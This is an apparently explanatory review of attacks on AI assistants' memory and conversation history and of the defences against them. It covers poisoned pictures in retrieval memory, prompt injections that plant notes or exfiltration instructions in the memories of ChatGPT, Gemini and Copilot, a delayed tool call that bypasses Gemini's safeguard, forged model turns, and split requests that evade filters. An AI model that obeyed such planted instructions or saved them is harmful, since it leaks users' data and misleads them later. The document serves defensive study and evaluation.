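
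In another test, the team used a picture to make OpenClaw, an agent running in a Discord chat, overwrite a file containing instructions about its tools. The changed file could cause harmful actions later. This effect is also delayed, but it depends on the agent saving something, whereas visual memory injection needs only the picture in the context.

Schlarmann and Hein point out that even a moderate average success rate is dangerous, because an attacker can test pictures in advance and publish only those that work. An attacker could also test pictures on a closed service, but none of these studies shows how to make a picture that stays inactive through a long conversation there and then produces a chosen message.

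### Pictures stored for later conversations

Some assistants keep pictures after a conversation ends and use retrieval memory to find them when a new question seems related. An altered picture can then affect a conversation the user starts weeks later.

In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) attacked five memory systems of this kind. They call the attack poisoning when the altered picture replaces one that the conversation has already described, and injection when it introduces a new subject, so that nothing in the memory contradicts it. For example, an assistant might store a photograph of a meal containing an allergen and later recall the meal as free of it.

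The attacker prepares the pictures using publicly available image models and needs no access to the target model or its memory. The attacker can change colour values by up to 16/255, twice Schlarmann and Hein's limit. Bouzidi and colleagues call this a weaker attacker than any in earlier work, and the attacker does need less knowledge. However, the attacker also has to alter the picture before the assistant receives it, perhaps through a compromised image host or malicious code in an app. Intercepting someone's own photographs is harder than posting a picture for strangers to download.

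The table shows results with GPT-4o as the model that reads the retrieved turns.

| Memory system | Poisoned picture retrieved | Poisoning success | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUGUSTUS | 54.4% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| MuRAG | 91.7% | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| Mem0 | 69.5% | 61.8% | 37.5% |
| NGMemory | 41.9% | 37.2% | 81.3% |
| UniversalRAG | 89.2% | 79.3% | 56.3% |

Bouzidi and colleagues report average success rates of 61.6% for poisoning and 58.4% for injection. The poisoning figure is probably a poor measure of the effect on answers, because the success rate is 89% of the retrieval rate in all five systems. That would be an unlikely coincidence if success depended on what the model wrote each time. The loss of correct answers, 16.7–17.5%, is a more useful result. GPT-4o could often still answer correctly from the text stored with the picture.

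For injection, an attack succeeded if the answer contained the false claim, which is a more direct test. But all five success rates are multiples of 1/16, apparently because each system was tested on only 16 questions. For UniversalRAG's 56.3%, the 95% confidence interval is about 33–77%. Storing the attacker's intended picture without disguising it as another gave almost the same average success rate, so the disguise made little difference, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate reduction in success.

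The researchers repeated the injection test on UniversalRAG with other commercial models. Success rates were 48.8% for GPT-4o mini, 56.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 62.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81.3% for GPT-4.1. An attacker can therefore use stored pictures to mislead closed models without access to their weights. The models were working with separate memory software, so the results don't show whether the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are vulnerable.

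In a test with GPT-4o mini, blurring the pictures reduced the average injection rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, and heavy JPEG compression reduced it to 18.8%. Social media sites commonly resize and compress uploads, which may also weaken visual memory injection. Schlarmann and Hein used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and do not report testing compression.

*Visual Inception* (2026) studies a similar attack on agents that recommend products. The stored picture is meant to come up often for the requests the attacker chose and rarely for others. The study measures a picture's influence by comparing how often the agent produces the attacker's outcome with and without the picture in memory. The same comparison would make Bouzidi and colleagues' poisoning results easier to interpret.

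### Instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot can also save notes about a user, such as a name or a preferred style of answer. The model writes a note by calling a memory tool, and the software supplies the notes in later conversations. If a document or picture from an outsider can make the model call that tool, it can add a false fact or an instruction to the notes. A planted instruction may be especially durable, since models in the text experiments described earlier kept following planted preferences long after the conversation had moved on.

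In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried three ways of planting notes in ChatGPT in 2024:

- a document in a connected Google Drive account, which added a note for every item on its list of instructions;
- an uploaded image, which also added notes;
- a web page, which failed at first and worked only some of the time after Rehberger changed the approach.

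Rehberger could add dozens of false notes at once or delete all existing ones. The post shows that these attacks were possible but gives no success rates. It suggests that OpenAI had added some protection for web pages but not for images or connected documents.

When ChatGPT changed its notes, it displayed "Memory updated" above its answer, and the user could click this to see the change. Users could delete individual notes, delete all of them or turn the feature off. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that it is a security problem if an outsider can change a user's stored information and affect all later conversations.

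The following month, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* described a web page that planted an instruction in the saved memories of someone using ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, ChatGPT sent the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker, even in new conversations. The instruction arrived as text on the page, but the attack used an image to send the stolen text out, because the app contacted the attacker's server to load it.

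OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, but according to Rehberger, websites and documents could still write notes. SecurityWeek's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that the security company Radware later got past ChatGPT's protections and planted lasting instructions in its memory.

### Delayed instructions in Gemini and Copilot

Google tried to prevent this kind of attack by generally keeping Gemini from calling sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how Rehberger bypassed this safeguard by delaying the tool call until the user's next message.

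A user asked Gemini to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. The instructions made Gemini include a condition in its summary that it should save certain false information if the user gave a simple reply such as yes or no. The summary ended with a question to encourage a reply. When the user answered, Gemini treated the answer as a request to save the information.

This attack doesn't require a forged turn. Gemini's summary and the user's reply were both genuine, so checking the history's integrity would reveal nothing wrong. A careful reader could also have noticed the condition in the text of the summary. Gemini displayed a notice when it used the memory tool, with a link to a page listing the saved information.

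Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024. Google considered it unlikely and low in impact, but did not rule out a fix. The attack requires a user to upload a malicious document and continue the conversation. Rehberger accepted that it resembles phishing, but thought that getting someone to continue would not be difficult.

The same approach worked on Microsoft's assistants in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes documents that made Microsoft 365 Copilot add or delete notes, and an uploaded file that had a similar effect on the consumer version. In one demonstration, the note planted in Microsoft 365 Copilot was an instruction to leak any password the user later typed. The only sign that the memory had changed was "Memory updated" in small print below the user's message.

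Microsoft reported that it had fixed the memory problems in December 2025 and the route for leaking data in March 2026. Rehberger suspects that the memory fix is mainly more training and better filters, which would make attacks less reliable but couldn't guarantee that untrusted text never causes a memory to be saved.

In June 2026, Microsoft described its protections for Microsoft 365 Copilot and credited Rehberger and two other researchers. Classifiers look for malicious instructions before the system saves a note, and another check compares an explicit request to save something with what the user wanted. Microsoft also said that changes to memory now appear in an organisation's audit logs. According to its April documentation, they didn't at that time. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks the checks stop.

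Another Copilot problem became public in August. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* says that a request to summarise a web page could plant instructions in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Changing the password or signing out of every session did not remove these instructions. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the flaw also affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, but PointGuard AI says public reports did not claim this. Microsoft has released fixes.

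### Companies that tried to plant recommendations

The cases above are demonstrations by security researchers, but in February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to get AI assistants to recommend them. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in industries including health, finance and law. Some of the companies had used free tools marketed as a way to increase their visibility in AI answers.

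The prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled message instructing it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. None of these attempts used an image.

The message arrives in the user's own turn, although someone else wrote it. A safeguard that treats web pages and documents as untrusted might let it through because it looks like a request from the user. The user did want a summary, which makes the extra request harder to distinguish from a genuine one.

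Microsoft's report is good evidence that businesses want to influence saved memories, but its figures count only attempts. They don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the recommendation, or whether it changed any later advice. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot.

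### What users can see and remove

The table summarises the documented cases that give details of what the user could see.

| Assistant | What carried the instruction | What the user could see | User's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Document, image or web page | Notice with a link to the change | Delete some or all notes; turn memory off; use a temporary chat without memory |
| Gemini | Uploaded document | Notice with a link to the saved information | Review the saved information |
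| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Document | Small notice below the user's message | View and remove notes; turn memory off |

Only the ChatGPT case used an image as the entry point. Viewing and deleting saved memories are better documented than editing them. In its June article, Microsoft says users should be able to review, edit and delete what an assistant remembers, but its February instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot cover only viewing notes, removing them and turning the feature off.

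These controls work best for a user who already suspects something. A notice that appears after the assistant has saved a note is easy to miss, and deleting the note doesn't undo the effects of advice the user has already followed. Rehberger recommends that assistants ask for confirmation before saving anything the user didn't clearly request. Such a request would have exposed the false notes in these demonstrations, though users who see many of them may start approving them without reading.

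Users can check written notes. An entry that names an unfamiliar company as a trusted source looks odd in a list of personal preferences. An altered photograph in a stored collection would look like the one the user uploaded, so viewing it would not reveal the problem. A wrong caption might reveal it, if the service displays its stored captions. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, using a language model to check the captions before they entered the memory did not reduce the attack success rate at all, because the false captions read like ordinary descriptions. A user who remembers the meal in the photograph would be more likely to notice the mistake.

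## Proving that the recorded history is genuine

Software can detect even a slight change to a stored photograph by comparing the file with a fingerprint made when the file arrived. The same comparison works for text, so a service can check a conversation's history integrity, meaning that the recorded turns match the ones that took place. Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft, who described the Context Compliance Attack, proposed two ways to protect history integrity. A service can keep the record on its own server, or sign the record before giving it to the client and check the signature when the record comes back.

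### Keeping the record on the server

In the bicycle conversation, the browser would send only an identifier and the request for a basket, and the server would supply the four earlier entries. The server would first check that the conversation belongs to the account making the request, because otherwise anyone who obtained the identifier could continue a stranger's conversation. It would then add the new message under the user's label and discard any model turn the browser sent.

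Keeping the history on the server would stop the bicycle shop's customer from editing the message list, and the most popular website chatbot plugin fixed the same flaw this way. It also saves bandwidth, since the browser no longer uploads the earlier pictures with each request. But an intruder who can write to the database can still change the record, and the server will store an invented dialogue that someone types into a single message. When the model's provider holds the record, application developers may still be able to add invented turns, as OpenAI allows.

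Russinovich and Salem warn that keeping every user's conversations could be expensive, and pictures take far more space than text. Stored conversations also contain private messages and photographs that an intruder could steal. A user who moves to another provider has to export the conversations, and the new provider can't tell whether the copy is genuine.

The application also depends on the server finding the record every time. In *Intermittent server-side failures of multi-turn image editing* (2026), a developer reported that Google's image models sometimes failed to continue stored conversations, and that one model had an almost total outage from 25 June to 4 July.

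### Signing each model turn

Signing lets the client keep the record. The server uses a secret key K to compute a message authentication code (MAC) from the record, a short string that nobody can produce without the key. A public-key signature would also let outsiders check the record, but a MAC is enough when the same server signs and checks. People commonly call both signatures.

Russinovich and Salem do not specify a design. One workable design signs each model turn together with the request it answers and the previous signature:

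sₖ = MAC_K(id, sₖ₋₁, uₖ, mₖ)

Here id identifies the account and the conversation, uₖ is the user's kth message, and mₖ is the model's reply to it. A hash stands in for each picture. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The first signature, s₁, has no predecessor, so it covers the identifier, the request for a red bicycle and the hash of the red picture. The second, s₂, covers the identifier, s₁, the request for blue and the hash of the blue picture.

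When the user asks for a basket, the client sends the two earlier requests, both pictures and both signatures along with the new message. The server recomputes the signatures in order and passes the conversation to the model only if they match the ones the client sent. The new message needs no signature because the user is free to write anything there.

| Change to the list | What the server finds | Result |
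|---|---|---|
| A green tricycle replaces the blue bicycle | The picture's hash differs, so s₂ doesn't match | Rejected |
| The request for blue now asks for green | s₂ doesn't match | Rejected |
| An invented model turn promises to draw a logo | The turn has no valid signature | Rejected |
| The first request and the red picture are missing | The server can't recompute s₁, which s₂ depends on | Rejected |
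| The red and blue exchanges have swapped places | Neither signature matches in the new order | Rejected |
| A signed turn comes from another conversation | The identifier differs | Rejected |
| The request for blue and the blue picture are missing | s₁ still matches, and nothing shows that s₂ existed | Accepted |

The last row is a replay, in which the client sends an older version of the conversation that was once complete. Someone could use this to delete a refusal and try again as often as they liked. To prevent this, the server can store the latest signature for each conversation and reject any list that ends earlier. A typical signature is 32 bytes, so this needs far less storage than keeping the pictures would. But it also blocks an honest user who wants to go back to the red bicycle and try a different colour, unless the service treats that as a separate operation.

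If someone alters a picture file after the server signs it, the hash detects the change even when it is too small to see, as with the slight colour changes in visual memory injection. But if an attacker alters the picture before the user uploads it, the server signs the altered version. The hash also stops matching after harmless changes, so an application that shrinks pictures to save tokens would have to send back the original files or ask the server to sign the smaller ones.

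### Honest reasons to edit a signed record

Signing lets the user keep the record on their own device, so the provider needn't store it, although the provider still receives the whole conversation with every request. But a user may want to remove a photograph of their children from the middle of a conversation, and developers routinely add invented turns, such as summaries and sample answers. A server that checks signatures can't distinguish these legitimate changes from tampering.

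The provider could instead accept unsigned turns and label them as written by the developer. That would preserve most of these uses, but it would work only if the model treated labelled text differently. In the role-probe experiments, models often judged who wrote a passage by its style, even when the label was wrong.

### What providers check today

Anthropic and Google attach protected data to their models' replies, mainly to preserve the model's reasoning between requests. Claude's reasoning reaches the developer in a "thinking block", whose signature field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Developers send the block back unchanged. Amazon, which also sells access to Claude, explains in *Thinking encryption* that the field verifies that Claude generated the block. In the examples in Anthropic's *Thinking*, the ordinary text next to the block has no signature.

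Anthropic's newer check covers more of the conversation. According to the company's *Preserved thinking*, the interface verifies that a thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

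It is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user who altered the turns before a thinking block could make Claude reveal the encrypted reasoning inside it.

The check doesn't make the message list trustworthy. A developer can have the affected thinking blocks removed, and the altered conversation then goes through. In the thinking mode that current Claude models use, a model turn doesn't need a thinking block, so the interface has nothing to verify in an invented turn without one. If the forger adds that turn after the last genuine block, the genuine blocks should still pass, because the check covers only what precedes each block.

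Anthropic's check also meant that honest developers might have to rewrite software that summarised old turns, inserted reminders or changed the available tools during a conversation. Anthropic now offers its own ways to summarise a conversation and change tools without failing the check. Developers can drop the thinking blocks as a temporary alternative, but this can make the model produce many more tokens.

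Google's thought signatures are also encrypted records of reasoning. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models require them for function calls (requests to use a tool) in the current turn, but leaving them off ordinary text causes no error. Developers can also supply a publicly documented placeholder for function calls that Gemini didn't make. When Google stores the conversation, its server handles the signatures automatically, according to *Gemini가 생각 중*, a Google guide in Korean.

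Google's documents conflict on whether Gemini 3 enforces signatures for image editing. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, as of February 2026, required a signature on the first part of each reply and on every generated image, and warned that the interface would reject a request without them. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, as of June, stated that Gemini 3 Pro Image does not enforce this requirement.

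Both may be right, since Google Cloud runs its own interface to the models. In late 2025, a developer reported in *400 Invalid Argument with thought_signature on text parts* that the image model had rejected a model turn without a signature and then rejected a made-up signature as invalid. A copy of the developer guide in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* (2026) shows that Google had marked the guide as deprecated by June 2026, so its rules may not apply to newer image models.

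Even a strict signature requirement may not protect the picture. Google describes the signatures as a way for the model to keep track of a picture's composition, but does not state in its guides that the interface compares a signature with the picture beside it. If it does not, a developer could keep a genuine signature and replace the picture of the blue bicycle with one of a tricycle. The developer guide also offered the placeholder for any conversation carried over from another model.

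Newer Claude models also reject requests in which the developer has written the start of the reply, although Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* encouraged this practice in 2025. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, posted by cormierjohn, quotes a Claude Opus 4.7 error message that the conversation "must end with a user message". A conversation can meet this requirement and still contain a forged assistant message, such as an offer that the user then accepts with "yes, please".

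| What the client sends back | What the interface checks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's reasoning | That Claude wrote it and, on the newest models, that nothing before it has changed | An edited conversation without the reasoning |
| Gemini's function calls | That calls in the current turn have a signature | Calls with the placeholder |
| Gemini's pictures | That a signature is present, though Google's documents disagree | Possibly another picture with a genuine signature |
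| Ordinary text in a model turn | Usually nothing | Invented text |

Neither company therefore provides general authentication for ordinary model text. Anthropic's check can detect changes to this text, but only if the text comes before a thinking block that the developer also sends. The interface usually accepts a model turn that a developer wrote from scratch as readily as a genuine one.

### The coverage theorem and its tests

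In November 2026, Giovanny and colleagues published a comparison of history-integrity defences, based on 3,249 sessions with text models. An attacker can introduce a false claim through the stored history, outside content such as search results, or the instructions in the current message. According to their "coverage theorem", a check on one of these places protects only that place.

The server hashes the stored history after each turn and compares the result with a new hash before the next turn. This detects any change and never raises a false alarm. For outside content, the server compares each item's recorded source with a list of expected sources. This check can detect a forged or missing source record, but not a false claim from a genuine source that an attacker has taken over.

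Instructions have no equivalent check. Giovanny and colleagues argue that no filter outside the model can detect malicious instructions without also flagging some legitimate ones. A filter that checks only the wording can't tell when two differently worded instructions have the same effect, and a filter that runs the model is exposed to the attack. They call this argument informal because they have not proved it in full.

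The theorem assumes that the attacker can't access the server's keys or the model's weights, and it covers only unauthorised changes. Much of it follows from the definitions, as the researchers acknowledge. The part about stored history, for example, restates what a hash function does.

The test results matched the theorem. The hash check detected all 126 altered histories on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini, with no false alarms in 600 unaltered sessions. These results mainly confirm that the software worked, because the check does not use the model. The table compares the hash check with other defences.

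| Defence | Altered histories detected | Direct orders to accept a falsehood detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checks using hashes or signatures | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four older defences against prompt injection | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |
| Two filters aimed at orders from untrusted sources | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The older defences raised false alarms because they looked for phrases such as "peer-reviewed", which also occur in ordinary conversations. Each false alarm rate comes from only 20 harmless sessions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from 18% to 57%. Three of the four defences normally reword the prompt and don't flag anything, so the rates probably reflect the phrase lists in this test more than the methods.

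The two newer filters cut the rate at which models accepted the falsehood to between 0% and 1.2%, but they failed when the researchers reworded the order as a statement of accepted fact, without brackets or commanding language. Gemini then accepted the false claim in 49.5% and 47.7% of answers with the filters, compared with 48.6% with no defence. The filters were meant to judge who had sent an instruction, but they evidently responded to its form. The test of the reworded version covered only Gemini, with 20 sessions per condition.

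An attacker who knew about the hash check changed the history in 20 sessions and replaced each stored hash with a new one. The check detected none of the changes. Anyone can compute a plain hash, so a server should compute it with a secret key and keep the key where an intruder in the conversation database can't reach it.

Detecting the altered histories did little to change the models' answers. The attack put a false fact in the model's earlier answer, which these models rarely accepted even without the check. GLM-4.5-Air accepted it in 2.7% of answers with the check and 2.5% without it. The check helped more against a separate collection of attacks on stored memories, reducing the success rate from 77.1% to 37.1% in 35 cases. Giovanny and colleagues did not test forged offers or forged pictures, so the check's benefit against those attacks is unknown.

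None of the checks flagged a false claim that the researchers had split into harmless-looking fragments. Gemini accepted the claim in 19.5% of answers after three fragments and 34.1% after ten. This technique resembles splitting a forbidden image request across several turns.

The checks also missed the researchers' target of adding less than 5% to the median response time, which rose by 11.6% for Gemini and 13.8% (about 3.3 seconds per turn) for GLM. Hashing takes microseconds, so most of the increase probably came from variation in the providers' response times.

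### Transcripts that outsiders can verify

These checks assume the server is honest. A court examining a chat record may have to consider whether the company changed it or the user edited an exported copy. In *VCT* (June 2026), Xing, Li and colleagues propose a record that both sides sign.

The system links each question-and-answer pair to the previous one using a hash. It then combines the hashes from all of a user's conversations into a single value, called a Merkle root, by repeatedly hashing them together. Changing any message changes the root. The user and the server both sign the root, so neither can later alter the record without invalidating the other's signature.

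The design also handles ordinary edits better than a single chain does. If the user returns to the red bicycle and asks for green, the system adds a second branch and keeps the blue one. If the user deletes a conversation, the system replaces its hash with a record of the deletion, which still commits to the earlier state. Users can share part of a conversation, which carries its own pair of signatures, and their devices can compare roots to check whether the server is showing them different histories.

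In a prototype, the cryptographic operations took at most a few milliseconds, and the extra data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text. The guarantees rest on standard assumptions about hashes and signatures, and they seem sound for the intended purpose. They don't cover cases where a user and a company agree to sign a false record. The system produces evidence for later examination, so a service would still have to verify the transcript before each request to stop a forged turn from reaching a model.

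### Trust labels on every token

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, August 2025) tries to build the protection into the model. Each token carries a signed trust level, with system instructions at the top, followed by the user, tools, documents and web pages. The method then restricts attention, the process by which a model uses information from one position in the text when it computes another. Gupta claims this makes it mathematically impossible for less trusted text to influence more trusted text.

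Gupta reports that the method reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, a text model, from 54% to 0% on one set of 100 prompts and from 48% to 0% on another set of 246. It more than doubled the response time, from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

The published formula does not support the claim. It lets position i read position j when

Tᵢ ≥ Tⱼ

where T is the trust level. A system instruction may therefore read a web page, but a web page may not read a system instruction. That could help keep the instruction secret. To stop the web page from influencing the instruction, the rule would have to work the other way round. The released code may differ from the formula, but the proof in the paper relies on a restriction that the formula doesn't impose.

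Reversing the rule would still leave the reply unprotected. In Gupta's design, generated text gets the lowest trust level of anything before it. After the model reads a web page, its reply has the same trust level as the page, so the theorem allows the page to influence it. An attacker usually wants to change the reply, not the internal representation of the system instruction.

The labels would also do little against forged history. The method has no trust level for the model's own earlier turns, and Gupta acknowledges that it doesn't address attacks within one level, such as one user message manipulating another. The 0% results may be accurate for those prompts, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

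### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on a model turn proves where it came from, but not that it is true or safe. Suppose the bicycle shop's customer asks the chatbot to write a scene in which a shop assistant offers 30% off. The server signs the reply because the chatbot wrote it. When the customer then asks to use the offer, every turn in the record is genuine. A server would also sign every turn of a conversation in which a user gradually obtained a forbidden picture.

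Signatures still make the attacker's work harder. Someone who can forge model turns can attribute anything to the model, including a detailed harmful answer that another model wrote. If the server accepts only signed turns, the attacker has to get the target model to produce that text first, and the model's safety training and any filters may prevent this.

Neither signatures nor a server-held record can restrict someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they control the software that builds the message list and can remove the check. If the computer signs the model's replies, they also have the key and can sign whatever they like. Microsoft's researchers suggest modifying such models to reject a history with an invalid signature. This might stop someone who runs the model unchanged, but anyone with the weights could remove the restriction by altering or retraining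 the model. A website that runs an open-weight model on its own server can still use signatures to stop visitors from forging turns, because visitors don't control the key or the software that checks the signatures.

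## Checking the whole conversation for harmful content

Even when every turn in a conversation is genuine, the turns together can amount to a forbidden request, and a filter that reads only the latest message will often miss it. To catch such requests, the filter could also check all the user's requests so far, the text that the memory mechanism sends to the image generator, or the finished picture.

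### What each check can catch

Suppose a cycling charity runs an image service for schools and forbids anything suggesting that children are better off without helmets. A user asks for three pictures of the same girl. In the first, she wears a helmet and finishes last in a race. In the second, she leaves the helmet on a bench, and in the third she stands on the winner's podium. No single picture breaks the rule, but together they suggest that she won because she took the helmet off.

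| What the filter reads | What it finds at the third request | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message | A girl on a podium | Passes |
| All the requests | The lost race, the abandoned helmet and the win, in order | Can block the third picture |
| Summary sent to the generator | Perhaps only "a girl in cycling clothes on a podium" | Passes if the summary omits the helmet |
| Latest picture | A girl with a trophy | Passes |
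| All the pictures | The whole story, but not the user's words | Can block it by working out how the pictures are related |

Checking the summary works better when the harm is in a single picture. The generator works from the same summary, so a detail missing from it will probably be missing from the picture too. In a story, though, the user already has the earlier pictures, so a detail dropped from the summary can still matter.

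Checking the finished picture can also catch problems that nobody asked for. If the user requested a girl riding down a hill and the generator left out her helmet, the fault would appear only in the picture.

### Scanning what the generator receives

Zhao and colleagues added a "memory scanner" to VisionFlow, their simulated image system, between the memory mechanism and the generator. The scanner checks every request with a full buffer, the summary with summary memory, and the retrieved turns with retrieval memory. The system rejects the request if OpenAI's moderation model flags this text. The usual filters on the newest message and the finished picture stay in place.

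The table shows how often Inception, the attack that splits a harmful request across several turns, succeeded against the scanner and against a second defence that describes the finished picture in words.

| Defence | VBCDE | UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Usual text and image filters | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Usual filters plus memory scanner | 27.7% | 21.3% |
| Caption check instead of the image filter | 41.7% | 36.0% |
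| Usual filters plus caption check | 26.7% | 24.7% |

The scanner stopped about five more requests per 100 on VBCDE and about two more per 30 on UnsafeDiff. Differences that small could be due to chance. The attack also needed slightly more queries, 14.1 instead of 12.2 on VBCDE and 11.8 instead of 10.3 on UnsafeDiff.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the scanner has so little effect because nothing in the memory recombines what Inception splits up. For example, Inception can replace "blood" with "red" and "liquid". The memory then contains those two words but not "blood", so the moderation model may find nothing to flag. The generator can still depict blood by drawing red liquid in the right place.

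If that is right, a more capable model might do better with the same text. Leng and colleagues, who studied hateful stories made of harmless-looking pictures, tested such a monitor. Before each new picture, the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads all the user's requests so far and ends the session if it detects hateful intent.

The monitor caught 97.3% of 110 hateful sequences and wrongly stopped two of 110 harmless ones (1.8%). The harmless sequences were a hard test because each was a hateful story changed as little as possible to make it harmless. In one pair, a hunter who insults three children becomes a friendly park ranger.

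Users often start with a picture of their own, and any harmful material in it doesn't appear in their written requests. When the monitor received both the requests and the user's first picture, it flagged 92.6% of 969 hateful stories and none of 990 harmless ones.

These results are much better than the memory scanner's, but the two systems were tested against different attacks. Inception rewords whatever the system blocks and tries again, while Leng and colleagues' requests didn't change in response to the monitor. The monitor would probably catch fewer stories from someone who adapted to it. Nobody has shown that it would recognise "red" and "liquid" as blood.

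### Checking the finished pictures

In Zhao and colleagues' caption check, a model describes the generated picture and a text filter checks the description, on the assumption that text filters work better than image filters. Replacing the image filter with this check made the attack more successful, perhaps because the captions omitted or softened the unsafe parts of a picture. Using both together made the attack less successful. Zhao and colleagues call the memory scanner their most effective defence, but on VBCDE the combination of caption check and image filter did one percentage point better.

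Descriptions also helped Leng and colleagues detect hateful stories from the finished pictures alone. They tested each detector on the same 969 hateful and 990 harmless sets of pictures, either joined into one image or given as a sequence.

| Detector | Pictures supplied as | Hateful sets caught | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing the story first | One image | 80.2% | 0.3% |
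| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judging directly | One image | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained for this task | Sequence | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without that training | Sequence | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | One image | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Q16 | One image | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | One image | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Sequence | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| LlavaGuard | One image | 0.0% | 0.0% |

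LlavaGuard was the most effective image filter against Inception, but it caught none of these stories, so a filter that detects unsafe images may still miss a harmful relation between safe ones. Writing a description first makes Gemini put that relation into words before it classifies the story.

The specially trained Qwen model learned from 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets. These sets used different versions of 30 of the 55 test stories, so the model's 78.9% score may overstate how well it would do on new stories.

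Even the best of these detectors missed about one hateful set in five, while the monitor that read the requests missed fewer than one in 30. But a social media site where someone posts the pictures doesn't have the requests, so it has to rely on the detectors.

### Looking for awkward wording

Zhao and colleagues also tried to detect divided requests by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 400 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 400 equally likely tokens. Joined fragments usually read less smoothly than a sentence, so a divided request should have a high perplexity.

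Honest users also build images from fragments, such as "make it blue", so the check can mistake them for attackers. Zhao and colleagues split harmless image requests into pieces and compared their scores with those of the attacks. At a limit of 400, the check flagged harmless requests about as often as attacks, or more often. At a limit of 1,000, it flagged a larger share of attacks than of harmless requests, but still missed over 80% of the attacks.

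The test may exaggerate the problem because the researchers split the harmless requests using Inception's own method, and real users might phrase their changes differently. But a filter that relies on awkward wording would still have trouble telling an attacker from someone who types in short phrases.

### A filter trained on whole conversations

Huang and colleagues' LLaVAShield checks conversations between users and vision-language models. It receives a list of forbidden categories and the full conversation, with each turn labeled by role and each picture numbered. It judges the user and the model separately, names any category that either has violated, and gives a reason. Separate verdicts matter because a model that refuses a harmful request has behaved safely even though the user has not.

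Huang and colleagues built LLaVAShield from the open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Training it on 4,045 dialogues from their MMDS dataset took about three hours on eight graphics processors. Some of the dialogues were copies in which the researchers had replaced the assistant's unsafe replies with safe ones. In others, they had removed the violated category from the list of rules and relabelled the dialogue as safe, to teach the filter to apply only the rules it was given.

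The researchers tested that second change on 50 unsafe dialogues by removing the violated categories from the list. LLaVAShield correctly flagged none of them, while GPT-5 mini still flagged the user in 30% and the model in 34%. A service with unusual rules, such as a medical site that permits nudity, needs a filter that can make this adjustment.

The main test used 330 other dialogues from MMDS.

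| Filter | Unsafe users caught | Unsafe model replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.6% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service (text only) | Not tested | 23.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B before training | 0.6% | 0.0% |

LLaVAShield flagged none of the 160 safe users and only three of the 201 dialogues with safe replies. But the test favours the filter, because an automated attack produced the unsafe dialogues for both training and testing, while the safe ones came from an existing collection of ordinary conversations. The filter could have scored well partly by learning to tell the two sources apart.

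Its results on unfamiliar data support that suspicion. ActorAttack, SafeDialBench and WildChat contain text conversations, and VLGuard contains single requests with a picture.

| Test | What the figure measures | LLaVAShield | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Harmful conversations caught | 87.8% | 53.5% |
| SafeDialBench | Harmful conversations caught | 99.1% | 45.9% |
| VLGuard | Harmful requests caught | 98.7% | 76.8% |
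| WildChat | Harmless users flagged | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| WildChat | Harmless model replies flagged | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| VLGuard | Harmless requests flagged | 35% | 2% |

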